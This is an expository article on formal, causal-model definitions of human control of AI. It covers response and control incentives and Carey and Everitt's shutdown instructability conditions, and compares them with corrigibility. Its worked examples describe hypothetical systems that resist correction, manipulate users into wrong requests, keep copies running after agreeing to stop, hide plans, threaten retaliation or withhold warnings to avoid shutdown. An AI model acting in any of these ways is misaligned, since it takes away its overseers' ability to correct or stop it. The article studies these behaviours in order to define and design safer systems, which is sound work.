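# Defining human control of AI by whether its behaviour depends on what people want and instruct

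## Wants, instructions and what it means for behaviour to depend on them

Human control of an AI system means, roughly, that people determine what the system does. That is too vague to test a system against. One family of more precise definitions says that people control a system if it would have behaved differently had they wanted something else, or told it to do something else. Computer scientists have written several formal versions of this. Philosophers use a related condition in work on "meaningful human control", and in the 1970s the political scientist Jack Nagel and the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained power among people similarly. The person or group whose control is in question is called the principal.

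What a system would do if people wanted something different matters because good behaviour is weak evidence of control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from the worry that a system with a long-term objective will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that objective, so more capable systems may resist correction. Such a system could do exactly what its principal wants for months, only because nobody has yet wanted anything it would resist.

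A principal's instructions can also differ from what the principal wants, because people misspeak, press the wrong button or ask for something on bad information. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. An instruction is what the principal tells the system to do, while a preference, or want, is what the principal favours, whether or not anyone hears of it. Carey and Everitt accordingly describe two ways for a human to have control. The system can follow the human's informed instructions, or it can have accurate information about what the human wants without them.

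### One assistant, four policies

Take an assistant with a single job. Each day it either sends a report or holds it back. On 95% of days the principal wants the report sent; on the other 5% something in it is confidential, and the principal wants it held. The principal also gives an instruction, "send" or "hold", which matches the wish 90% of the time, whichever the wish is. (A 10% error rate is high for so simple a message, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.)

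A policy is the rule by which the assistant's observations determine its decisions. One policy is to always send. The assistant would then be right on 95% of days, and nothing the principal wanted or said would change its behaviour. If it followed the instruction instead, it would be right on 90% of days. If it could read the principal's wish directly and act on it, it would be right every day, but changing only the instruction would not change its behaviour. If it did the opposite of whatever the principal said, it would be right on only 10% of days, but its behaviour would depend on the instruction as completely as it would if it followed the instruction.

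So the assistant that ignores its principal serves the principal better than the one that follows instructions, though by luck and not through any power of the principal's. Even an assistant that tries to satisfy the principal can end up ignoring instructions. Suppose it has to guess the principal's wish from the base rate and today's instruction. The principal says "hold" on 14% of days. On 4.5% of days the principal means it, and on 9.5% the principal wanted the report sent and slipped. After a "hold", the odds are therefore about two to one that the principal wants the report sent, so an assistant that makes the best use of this evidence always sends it. Following instructions becomes the better policy only once they are right more than 95% of the time.

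Milli and colleagues gave an early formal statement of this trade-off. In their model, a human who knows her own preferences gives an order in each round. A robot that doesn't know her preferences infers them from her orders, then decides whether to comply. A robot that makes the best use of this evidence never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the human never errs. As a robot's estimate of her preferences approaches the truth, the rate at which it does what she orders approaches the rate at which her orders are right. The paper's term for the first rate is "obedience", but it measures how often the robot's actions match the orders, not whether they depend on them. The wish-reading assistant also acts as instructed on the 90% of days when the instruction is right, but it doesn't act because of the instruction on any of those days.

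This advantage over obedience depends on an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Such a robot will refuse even the first order if no preference in its model would make that order the best choice. An assistant whose model left out confidentiality would interpret every wish as "send", even if the principal said "hold" every day.

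### Setting a variable and merely observing it

The formal definitions use structural causal models to specify what "would have behaved differently" means. Such a model has variables, an equation that determines each variable's value from its direct causes, and outside factors that the model leaves unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether meat is on the grill.

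For the assistant, three variables will do:

- Wish = send with probability 0.95, otherwise hold.
- Instruction = the wish, unless the principal slips, in which case it is the reverse. A slip has probability 0.10, independently of the wish.
- Action = whatever the policy makes of the instruction or the wish.

In the equations, a change in the wish can change the instruction, but not the reverse.

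An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and researchers write it as do(X = x). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as replacing the variable's equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the example, do(instruction = hold) might represent a tester typing "hold" on the principal's keyboard on days chosen by coin toss.

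The tester's days differ from the days in the log on which the principal said "hold". On those logged days, the principal really wants the report held about 32% of the time (0.045/0.14), because the word is evidence of the wish. The principal wants it held on only the ordinary 5% of the tester's days, since the word then gives no information about the wish.

The wish-reading assistant's actions correlate with the instruction but do not depend on it. In its log, the assistant holds the report on 32% of "hold" days and on fewer than 1% of "send" days. When the tester chooses the instruction, the assistant holds the report on 5% of days whichever word the tester types. The correlation in the log comes entirely from the wish, which drives both the instruction and the action, so anyone who looked only at the log would wrongly conclude that the assistant heeds the instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia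 of Philosophy has a case with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both eat bananas and suffer migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she has eaten a banana and 12% on days when she has not. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the chance is 26% either way.

The table describes the four policies. The last two columns give the share of days on which the assistant holds the report under each intervention, with the figure for "hold" before the figure for "send".

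| Policy | Does what the principal wants | Agrees with the instruction | Holds under do(wish = hold) / do(wish = send) | Holds under do(instruction = hold) / do(instruction = send) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 95% | 86% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Follow the instruction | 90% | 100% | 90% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| Read the wish | 100% | 90% | 100% / 0% | 5% / 5% |
| Do the opposite | 10% | 0% | 10% / 90% | 0% / 100% |

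When behaviour depends on a wish or an instruction, the two figures in a cell differ. The follower's behaviour depends on the wish as well as the instruction, because the wish normally produces the instruction, though the principal's mistakes in giving instructions weaken this connection.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion, given what in fact happened. Suppose the follower sent the report yesterday after the principal said "send". Would it have held the report had the principal wanted it held? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-step procedure for answering such questions. The first step uses the facts to update the probabilities of the outside factors. A "send" is nearly always sincere, so the chance that the principal did not slip yesterday is 0.855/0.86, or about 99.4%. The second step sets the wish to "hold". The third runs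 the equations forward with the updated probabilities, and the follower holds the report with probability 99.4%. Without the first step the answer would be 90%, which is right for a future day because nobody has evidence about it yet.

### What a definition has to settle

Defining control in this way requires choosing which human variable to vary, what must change in response, whether it must change in the direction people want, and over what range of changes the dependence must hold.

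The wish-reading assistant passes if the human variable is what the person wants, and fails if it is the instruction. But when people change their minds, what they say usually changes too. The example's equation for the instruction accounts for this. Carey and Everitt make it explicit by using one function for a change in what the human values and another for the accompanying change in the human's behaviour. This allows for a principal who changes their mind but keeps giving the old instruction, in which case the instruction-following assistant always fails them and the wish-reading assistant never does.

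A definition could require that a change in what people want or instruct alters the system's decision, the probability of that decision, or the outcome. A decision can depend on an instruction even when its probability does not. Suppose an assistant sends a report on half of all days, whatever the tester types. It may be choosing at random and ignoring the instruction. It may instead be following the instruction on a random half of days and doing the opposite on the rest, in which case each action depends on what the tester typed, although the overall frequency stays the same. A decision may also fail to produce the intended outcome. Carey and Everitt use separate variables for an AI system's decision to obey a shutdown request and for the shutdown itself, because a system may comply while other agents it created earlier keep running.

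The ordinary causal notion of dependence has no direction, so direction is easy to overlook. Everitt and colleagues count a policy as responding to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision in some setting of the outside factors. By that test, the assistant that does the opposite of its instruction responds to it just as the follower does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these cases when discussing asbestos and lung cancer. "Sensitive" people develop the disease only if they are exposed, "reverse sensitive" people develop it only if they are not, "doomed" people develop it whether or not they are exposed, and "immune" people never develop it. Suppose the instruction "send" replaces exposure and a sent report replaces the disease. Then the follower is sensitive, the contrary assistant is reverse sensitive, and the assistant that always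 sends is doomed. The wish-reader is doomed on days when the principal wants the report sent and immune on other days.

Reversed dependence can still be control. A principal who knew about the reversal could say "hold" to have the report sent, and would get their way except when they made a mistake. The contrary assistant takes control away from a principal who expects it to do as they say. Behaviour can also go against what a person instructs while still following what they want. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the reverse of what the user asks, and as a result still shuts down whenever the user would be better off for it.

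The range of changes can be very narrow. For Everitt and colleagues, a system "responds" if its behaviour changes for just one alternative value in one setting, so an assistant that ignored its instructions on 999 days in 1,000 would still qualify. Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience is much stricter in one respect, because the system must shut down with probability one if an intervention sets the human's request to "shut down". They also define a weaker version, obedience "on distribution", which covers only requests that the human would make under the system's policy. The two versions differ greatly when requests are rare. If the principal of the reporting assistant never said "hold", all four policies would pass the weaker test for that instruction, including the one that always sends, but only the follower would pass the strict test. The strict test still covers only one value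 of the instruction, so an assistant that held the report every day, whatever the principal said, would also pass it.

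## Response incentives: when the best policy must react to the principal

The four policies of the reporting assistant were fixed in advance. Designers of trained systems rarely write a policy themselves; they choose an objective, and training searches for a policy that scores well on it. Everitt and colleagues ask which variables an agent must react to in order to score as well as possible on its objective. If the principal's instruction is one of them, an agent that ignores the instruction will score worse.

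### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent maximises. Structure nodes stand for everything else, such as what the principal wants. An arrow into a decision node is an information link and means the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

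The reporting assistant's diagram has four arrows, with a utility of 1 if the action matches the wish and 0 otherwise:

- Wish → Instruction
- Instruction → Action
- Action → Utility
- Wish → Utility

The diagram contains no numbers, so the same diagram fits a principal who slips on 10% of days or on 1%. A structural causal influence model adds an equation for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the outside factors. A policy supplies the decision's equation, which turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model in which a tester can intervene.

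In this definition, the intervention happens after the agent has chosen its policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call such changes "post-policy interventions" in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, because the agent cannot change its policy in response to them. The assistant chose its policy for ordinary use and does not know that a tester is now choosing its instructions by coin toss. If it knew, it would ignore the instructions and always send the report.

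### The definition, with numbers

Let D(ε) be the agent's decision when the outside factors have setting ε, and let Dₓ(ε) be its decision in the same setting under do(X = x). A policy responds to X if D(ε) ≠ Dₓ(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy, meaning every policy with the highest expected utility available, responds to X.

The instruction has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. When the principal slips on 10% of days, the assistant's best policy is to always send, so the instruction has no response incentive. When the principal slips on only 3% of days, following the instruction is right 97% of the time and is the only optimal policy. The instruction then has a response incentive, and so does the wish, because changing the wish changes the instruction. At exactly 5%, following the instruction and always sending are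 each right 95% of the time. An assistant might follow the instruction, but there is no response incentive because always sending, which ignores the instruction, is also optimal.

The same reasoning applies to an instruction that has no chance of being given, because the agent loses nothing however it would respond. Emergency orders can be like this if they never occur in the situations for which the agent optimises.

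### The graphical test

Everitt and colleagues also show how to tell from the arrows alone whether a response incentive is possible. Their test uses d-separation, a rule for deciding when one variable can carry information about another, given what is already known. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates causal graphs with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls.

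Information can travel along a path whichever way the arrows point, but what the observer knows can open or close the path:

- **Chain (burglar → alarm → call).** The call is evidence of a burglar until the observer knows whether the alarm went off. After that, it adds nothing.
- **Fork (instruction ← wish → utility).** The instruction is evidence about which action will earn utility until the observer knows the wish.
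- **Collider (burglar → alarm ← earthquake).** Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated to begin with. Once the observer knows that the alarm went off, or hears from the security company, ruling out an earthquake makes a burglar more likely.

A path is open if information can pass through every node along it. Two variables are d-separated if no path between them is open, and they are then independent whatever the model's parameters are.

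The test for a response incentive on a variable X has three steps:

1. Take each observation in turn, treating the decision and all the other observations as known. If an open path connects it to a utility node that the decision can affect, the observation is *requisite*. If there is no such path, it cannot help the agent.
2. Delete the information links from all observations that are not requisite. What remains is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.
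3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision, following the arrows forwards. The diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when such a path survives.

"Admits" means that at least one choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive. The proof relies on the fact that, whatever the numbers, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If no path from X survives, changing X cannot affect those observations, so that policy does not respond to X. If a path does survive, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which useful information reaches the decision along that path and every optimal policy must respond to X.

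Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions, but does not want to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. It also assumes that gender affects none of these.

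In the first step, gender has no open path to accuracy, because its only arrow leads to the prediction, and knowing the prediction and the school closes every route from there. The high school is requisite, because it is informative about education and therefore about the grade. The second step therefore deletes the link from gender to the prediction and keeps the link from the school. In the third step, the path from race to high school to prediction remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, because the school already provides all the information about the grade that race could.

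If race has a response incentive, every optimal predictor is "counterfactually unfair", meaning that changing an applicant's race would change some predictions. Everitt and colleagues propose withholding the applicant's high school from the predictor, which removes the path from race to the prediction. In this small example, that leaves the predictor with only gender, which doesn't improve its predictions, so it can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone.

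### Applying the test to an instruction

For an instruction, the designer usually wants the path to remain. Everitt and colleagues say that it may be desirable for a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. They do not work through a diagram for ordinary instructions, but the derivation is short.

The reporting assistant observes only the instruction. With the action known, the instruction is still connected to utility through the wish. That path is a fork, and it is open because the assistant does not observe the wish. The instruction is therefore requisite, and its link to the action stays. The diagram admits a response incentive on the instruction and on the wish, which is one arrow further back.

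If the assistant also observes the wish, this closes the fork, so the second step deletes the link from the instruction. A response incentive remains possible on the wish but not on the instruction. A fitness tracker example in the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues has the same structure. A system recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps. The estimate carries information about the user's activity, but it doesn't help a system that already has the step count.

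The incentive also disappears if the objective ignores what the principal wants. Suppose the designer rewards the assistant for every report it sends. Then there is no arrow from the wish to utility, and the instruction contains no useful information. If the designer instead rewards the assistant for doing as instructed, this adds an arrow from the instruction to utility, and the instruction remains requisite even if the assistant can observe the wish.

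| What the assistant observes | What utility depends on, apart from the action | Response incentive possible on the instruction? | Response incentive possible on the wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Wish | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction and wish | Wish | No | Yes |
| Instruction and an imperfect reading of the wish | Wish | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction | Nothing else | No | No |
| Instruction and wish | Instruction | Yes | Yes, through the instruction |

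The third row is probably the most realistic, and it shows that a response incentive can be possible according to the diagram and still be absent. Suppose the principal slips on 3% of days, so an assistant with no other evidence should follow instructions. Suppose it also has a reading of the principal's wish that is wrong on one day in 1,000, independently of the slips. If the reading is "hold" and the instruction is "send", the odds are about 1.6 to one that the principal wants the report held. If the reading is "send" and the instruction is "hold", the odds are nearly 600 to one that the principal wants it sent. The assistant should follow the reading every time, so the instruction has no response incentive.

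An assistant can therefore lose its incentive to follow instructions well before it knows perfectly what the principal wants. A designer who wants it to keep following instructions has to make its objective depend on the instructions themselves, or accept that the principal's control will depend on the assistant's estimate of what the principal wants.

### Influencing the instruction instead of responding to it

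An agent may also benefit from changing a variable. Everitt and colleagues say that X has an *instrumental control incentive* if, in some situation the agent might observe, every optimal policy π* satisfies

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision d. Here U is total utility under π*, and U(X_d) is what utility would be if X took the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision continued to determine everything else. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes expected utility, X has a control incentive. The graphical test is simpler than the one for response incentives: the diagram must contain a directed path from the decision to X and on to utility.

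*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between control and response incentives with a lecturer who cares about students' test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance has a control incentive. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance. The lecturer knows that number but cannot change it, so it has a response incentive but no control incentive. Student illness has neither incentive, because the lecturer cannot foresee or affect it. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, but these have neither incentive because they have no bearing on the test results.

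A designer would like the assistant to take the principal's instruction into account but have no reason to change it. For any single decision, a response incentive on the instruction rules out a control incentive on it. A response incentive needs a path from the instruction to the decision, and a control incentive needs a path from the decision to the instruction. Together these paths would form a loop, which the diagram cannot contain.

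Making an assistant responsive to instructions can give it a reason to influence them through its earlier decisions. Suppose the assistant briefs the principal in the evening and receives its instruction the next morning. If it will follow that instruction, there is a path from the briefing to the instruction, then to the morning's action and to utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the instruction for the evening's decision. That path would not exist if the assistant were going to ignore the instruction.

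If the assistant has engineered an instruction, that instruction no longer conveys what the principal wants, even though the morning's action still depends on it completely. Everitt and colleagues connect this with Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would seek to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. They interpret this as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. The designer can have someone else write the briefing, which removes the path by which the assistant influences the instruction. Otherwise, the designer has to change the objective so that the assistant gains nothing by influencing the instruction, as indifference methods aim to do.

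However, removing every control incentive on the instruction would go too far. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" before the principal commits to an instruction may reduce slips, but it does so by influencing the instruction to gain utility, so it meets the definition as a deceptive briefing does. The definition does not distinguish between helping principals express what they want and getting them to say something else.

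Some training methods limit how far ahead these incentives extend. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training agents on immediate reward and an overseer's approval, applies the control-incentive test to each action separately. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise reward over a whole sequence of actions, has control incentives on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has them only on the current step's state, reward and approval. A MONA agent would have no incentive to write a misleading briefing to influence the next morning's instruction, but it could still have an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the briefing.

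### What a response incentive leaves open

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, expects incentive concepts to fit AI systems better than they fit people, because training gives AI systems explicit objectives, while people only loosely resemble maximisers of any objective. But a response incentive describes optimal policies, so it only predicts what a sufficiently capable agent will do. A trained system that hasn't learned an optimal policy might fail to respond to a useful instruction, or react to a useless one because of an accident in its training data.

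The graphical test also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives, a limitation that comes from using no numbers. The test also doesn't require the response to go in the right direction, because a reward for following instructions and a reward for being the contrary assistant have the same diagram.

The designer must also know the correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is easier for AI systems than in many other uses of causal models, since many of the arrows follow from how people design the agent and its objective. But the choice of what to count as the agent can change which incentives the analysis finds. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the total reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent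 is the whole system and its utility is the reward, the next state of the environment has a control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the physical system and any harm it does are the same.

### Several decisions, several channels and later work

The 2021 theorem covers one decision, but an assistant normally makes many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to extend the analysis. The first fixes the policies for all the other decisions and analyses the remaining one, as in the evening briefing example. This can mislead if the other policies would adapt to the change under study, though the problem is less serious for response incentives, because their definition already holds the policy fixed while something else changes. The second treats the agent's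 entire policy as a single decision. It works only when there is a single agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

The first step of the test, identifying the observations that can matter, is harder when an agent makes several decisions, because it may forget things between them. Carey reports that a complete graphical test exists if the agent forgets only what is no longer useful for choosing well. If the agent may forget useful information, the existing tests sometimes cannot settle whether an observation matters. Carey proves that it can matter in one class of diagrams with this kind of forgetting, but there is still no complete test for this case.

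A principal may also choose what to say based on how the assistant is likely to respond, for example by exaggerating to be heard. An ordinary influence diagram has only one decision-maker, so the principal's words are just another variable. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes the extension to multi-agent influence diagrams, in which each party chooses in response to the others.

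Carey's thesis also extends response incentives from single variables to sets of them, which matters when a principal has more than one way to give an order. Suppose each instruction reaches the assistant both by voice and in writing, always with the same content, and is reliable enough to be worth following. One optimal policy ignores the written message and another ignores the voice message, so neither message has a response incentive of its own. The pair does have one, because every optimal policy responds to at least one of the two. Someone who tested each channel separately would wrongly conclude that the assistant had no reason to follow instructions.

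Later papers use the diagrams for other purposes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent built on a language model draws up a causal influence diagram of its own task, consults it when acting and revises it after each interaction. People can check this diagram, but it is weaker evidence about the agent's incentives than one derived from the agent's design.

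*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the 2021 analysis "descriptive" because the analysis identifies incentives already present in a given causal graph. The paper proposes installing an incentive in a running agent and measuring how much the agent's behaviour changes. By this measure, an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has zero effect, however its designers describe it. The tester at the principal's keyboard measures the effect of instructions in a similar way.

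## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

A system may respond to an instruction in the wrong direction, and the instruction itself may be a mistake or the result of manipulation. Carey and Everitt address both problems for the instruction to shut down. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it shuts down on request, the human makes that request whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, and shutting down does no harm on average. They focus on shutdown because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and they think solving this case is probably key to handling instructions in general.

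### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a causal influence diagram that contains the chain

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is the system's first decision, which covers whatever it does before the human decides whether to stop it. A chatbot might steer the conversation, for example, or start a copy of itself elsewhere.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and H = 1 lets the system carry on.
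- D₂ is the system's second decision, in which it responds to the request.
- S records whether the system and any agents it has created have shut down. S = 0 means that they all have.
- U is the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level.

Other variables can lie along the chain, and other arrows can bypass parts of it. A longer interaction is a series of these problems, one for each moment at which the system could shut down. In each, D₂ is the decision at that moment and D₁ stands for all earlier decisions.

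The model resembles one in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the idea of a "corrigible" AI system, one that cooperates with attempts to correct it. In that earlier model, an agent acts, programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that would make an agent shut down willingly, so the utility in their model is the agent's. Carey and Everitt add the human's utility, which lets them ask whether shutting down was good for the human. They also let H depend in any way on what the human knows, so they don't assume that the human chooses sensibly.

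The decision to obey is separate from the shutdown because either can happen without the other. A system might agree to stop while its copies keep running (D₂ = 0, S = 1), or a human might unplug a robot that has decided to carry on (D₂ = 1, S = 0). Carey and Everitt's model takes the meaning of S as given, but they note that simply switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

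### What each condition rules out

Obedience requires certain shutdown whenever an intervention sets the request to "shut down":

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

A chatbot that is told to stop fails the obedience condition if it closes the current window and opens another to continue the conversation. It also fails if it agrees to stop but cannot, because the condition depends on whether the system shuts down (S), not on its decision (D₂). For the same reason, a robot that can be reliably unplugged passes even if it would otherwise keep running.

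An obedient system can still avoid shutdown by making sure that nobody requests it, for example by hiding its plans. Carey and Everitt therefore require vigilance. A human is vigilant if

E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H] implies H = 0

Here pa_H is the information the human has when deciding. The left-hand side of the inequality is the human's expected utility under the system's actual policy, without intervention. The right-hand side is their expected utility if shutdown is forced. The system's policy must ensure that the human is vigilant with probability one. Requesting shutdown too often does not violate vigilance, so a human who always requests it is vigilant however little they know.

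*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a proposal for modifying an agent's goals so that it accepts correction, describes vigilance as keeping the human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial. The formula requires less. Suppose that continuing a conversation does the user 1 unit of good nine times in ten and 5 units of harm the tenth time, and only the chatbot can tell which will happen. Without a warning, the user can expect 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from continuing and zero from stopping, so the user counts as vigilant without ever requesting shutdown, and the harmful conversations go ahead. Vigilance doesn't require the chatbot to warn the user before each harmful conversation, even though warnings would let the user stop those conversations and would raise the average to 0.9. If the harm were 10 units, the average without warnings would fall to −0.1, and an uninformed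 user would have to stop every conversation to be vigilant.

A system can also satisfy obedience and vigilance by making shutdown worse than carrying on. Suppose a chatbot persuades its user to keep the only copy of some important records with it, so that shutting it down would cost the user 3 units. It can then do 2 units of harm, and a vigilant user need not stop it, because −2 is better than −3. A threat to retaliate against shutdown would work in the same way. To close this loophole, Carey and Everitt require caution:

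E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

This expectation includes the effects of the first decision, so a system also fails if it does enough lasting harm before the human can stop it. Carey and Everitt say caution means that shutdown is always possible without disutility, but the formula constrains only the average. Shutdown could leave the user 3 units worse off on one day in ten, provided that it left them a third of a unit better off on each of the others.

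### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt illustrate the conditions with a chatbot that its designers have trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation (L = 1) and half would be better off without it (L = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0), and later decides whether to continue (O = 1) or stop (O = 0). Three equations determine the rest:

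- H = M ⊕ L. Users who have not been through any manipulation ask for what they want, and manipulated users ask for the opposite.
- S = O. The chatbot's decision settles whether it shuts down.
- U = S(2L − 1). A continued conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who doesn't. Shutdown is worth zero to both.

Under the *respect-obey* policy, the AI leaves users alone and does what they ask. Users who value the conversation continue it and get utility 1, and the rest stop it and get 0, so expected utility is 1/2.

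The *manipulate-invert* policy manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. Someone who would rather stop is manipulated into asking to continue, and the chatbot shuts down. Someone who values the conversation is manipulated into asking to stop, and the chatbot continues. Every user gets the same outcome as under respect-obey, and expected utility is again 1/2. But if a tester sets the request to "shut down", the chatbot always continues, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is zero and the policy is not obedient.

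Applying the same equations to four more policies shows which conditions each one meets. All six policies meet the caution condition, because shutdown is worth zero to everyone.

| Policy | Utility for users who value the conversation / users who don't | Expected utility | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | 1 / 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate-invert | 1 / 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
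| Manipulate, then obey | 0 / −1 | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect, then invert | 0 / −1 | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Respect, never shut down | 1 / −1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Respect, always shut down | 0 / 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Manipulate-invert ensures vigilance even though it makes every user ask for the wrong thing. A user who wants to stop says "continue", but the chatbot then shuts down, so the user is no worse off than after a forced shutdown. Vigilance rules out manipulation only when it leads to a worse result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the condition so that the human compares shutdown with the system's proposed action going ahead. By that comparison, the manipulated user makes a mistake in saying "continue", because continuing would be worth −1 to them.

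Only respect-obey and the policy that always shuts down are shutdown instructable. The second is useless to the half of users who value the conversation, but the definition doesn't require a system to be useful.

### Why an instructable system is beneficial

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. They then prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial:

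1. Consider each body of information the human might have when deciding. In some of these situations, which we can call bad, expected utility under the system's policy is lower than under a forced shutdown.
2. In a bad situation, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system shuts down. Obedience concerns requests that an intervention imposes, but imposing a request on a human who is making it anyway changes nothing. Expected utility is therefore the same as under a forced shutdown.
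3. In every other situation, expected utility is at least as high as under a forced shutdown, because otherwise the situation would be bad.
4. Averaging over all the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. The human's information comes before D₂, so forcing a shutdown doesn't change how likely each situation is.
5. Caution says that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Vigilance and obedience together mean that bad situations never arise. A situation is bad only if the policy does strictly worse in it than a forced shutdown would. But by step 2 the system shuts down in any such situation, so it does equally well, which is a contradiction. Under respect-obey, for example, a user who doesn't value the conversation stops it and gets zero, the same as under a forced shutdown.

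The guarantee covers only the average over everything that might happen, so it allows serious harm on particular occasions, such as the tenth conversation with the chatbot that gives no warnings. It also depends on the human, and Carey and Everitt describe instructability as a joint property of the human and the system. If a user who doesn't value the conversation walks away and leaves the respect-obey chatbot running, vigilance fails even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

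The reverse does not hold, since manipulate-invert is beneficial but not instructable. Nayebi shows more generally that benefit and corrigibility can occur separately, using a one-round game where an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. Some policies in this game meet the relevant formal requirements for corrigibility but give the human negative expected utility, while others benefit the human without being corrigible. Nayebi then applies Carey and Everitt's proof to show that a particular corrigible design is beneficial, but has to assume that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt's definition instead requires the system to ensure that the human is vigilant.

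### Requests that never occur

A policy is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it is cautious, ensures vigilance and is obedient on distribution, so that no shutdown request the human actually makes fails:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

The benefit proof also works for the weak version, because it relies on the system shutting down in bad situations, and a vigilant human requests shutdown in those. Full obedience matters when people might change what they want. If every user valued the conversation, a chatbot that left them alone and never shut down would be weakly instructable, with an expected utility of 1, but the first user who wanted to stop would get a utility of −1. Carey and Everitt use full obedience to establish that a system doesn't obstruct people who change their minds.

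Manipulate-invert fails even the weak condition. Half of its users ask it to shut down, and it carries on every time.

### Comparison with corrigibility

Soares and colleagues say that a corrigible system must at least:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers;
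4. preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Carey and Everitt argue that obedience covers all of this except manipulation and deception. An obedient system shuts down on request. The request must reach the system, so the button must work. Any systems that the obedient system has created must also stop, because S includes them.

The match is not exact. Soares and colleagues also want programmers to be able to alter the system, but a shutdown instructable system could resist every attempt to edit it while it was running. A system that cannot repair its broken shutdown button but reports the fault satisfies their third criterion, yet is not obedient. A system whose button never breaks can be obedient without any tendency to repair it.

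Carey and Everitt's main concern about manipulation is that a powerful system might use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. They say that a cautious system which ensures vigilance cannot do this. That claim is slightly too strong for withheld information. The chatbot that gives no warnings is obedient, cautious and ensures vigilance, but its silence keeps it running through conversations that an informed user would have stopped. It can stay silent only if the user stops it whenever carrying on would be worse on average, given what the user knows.

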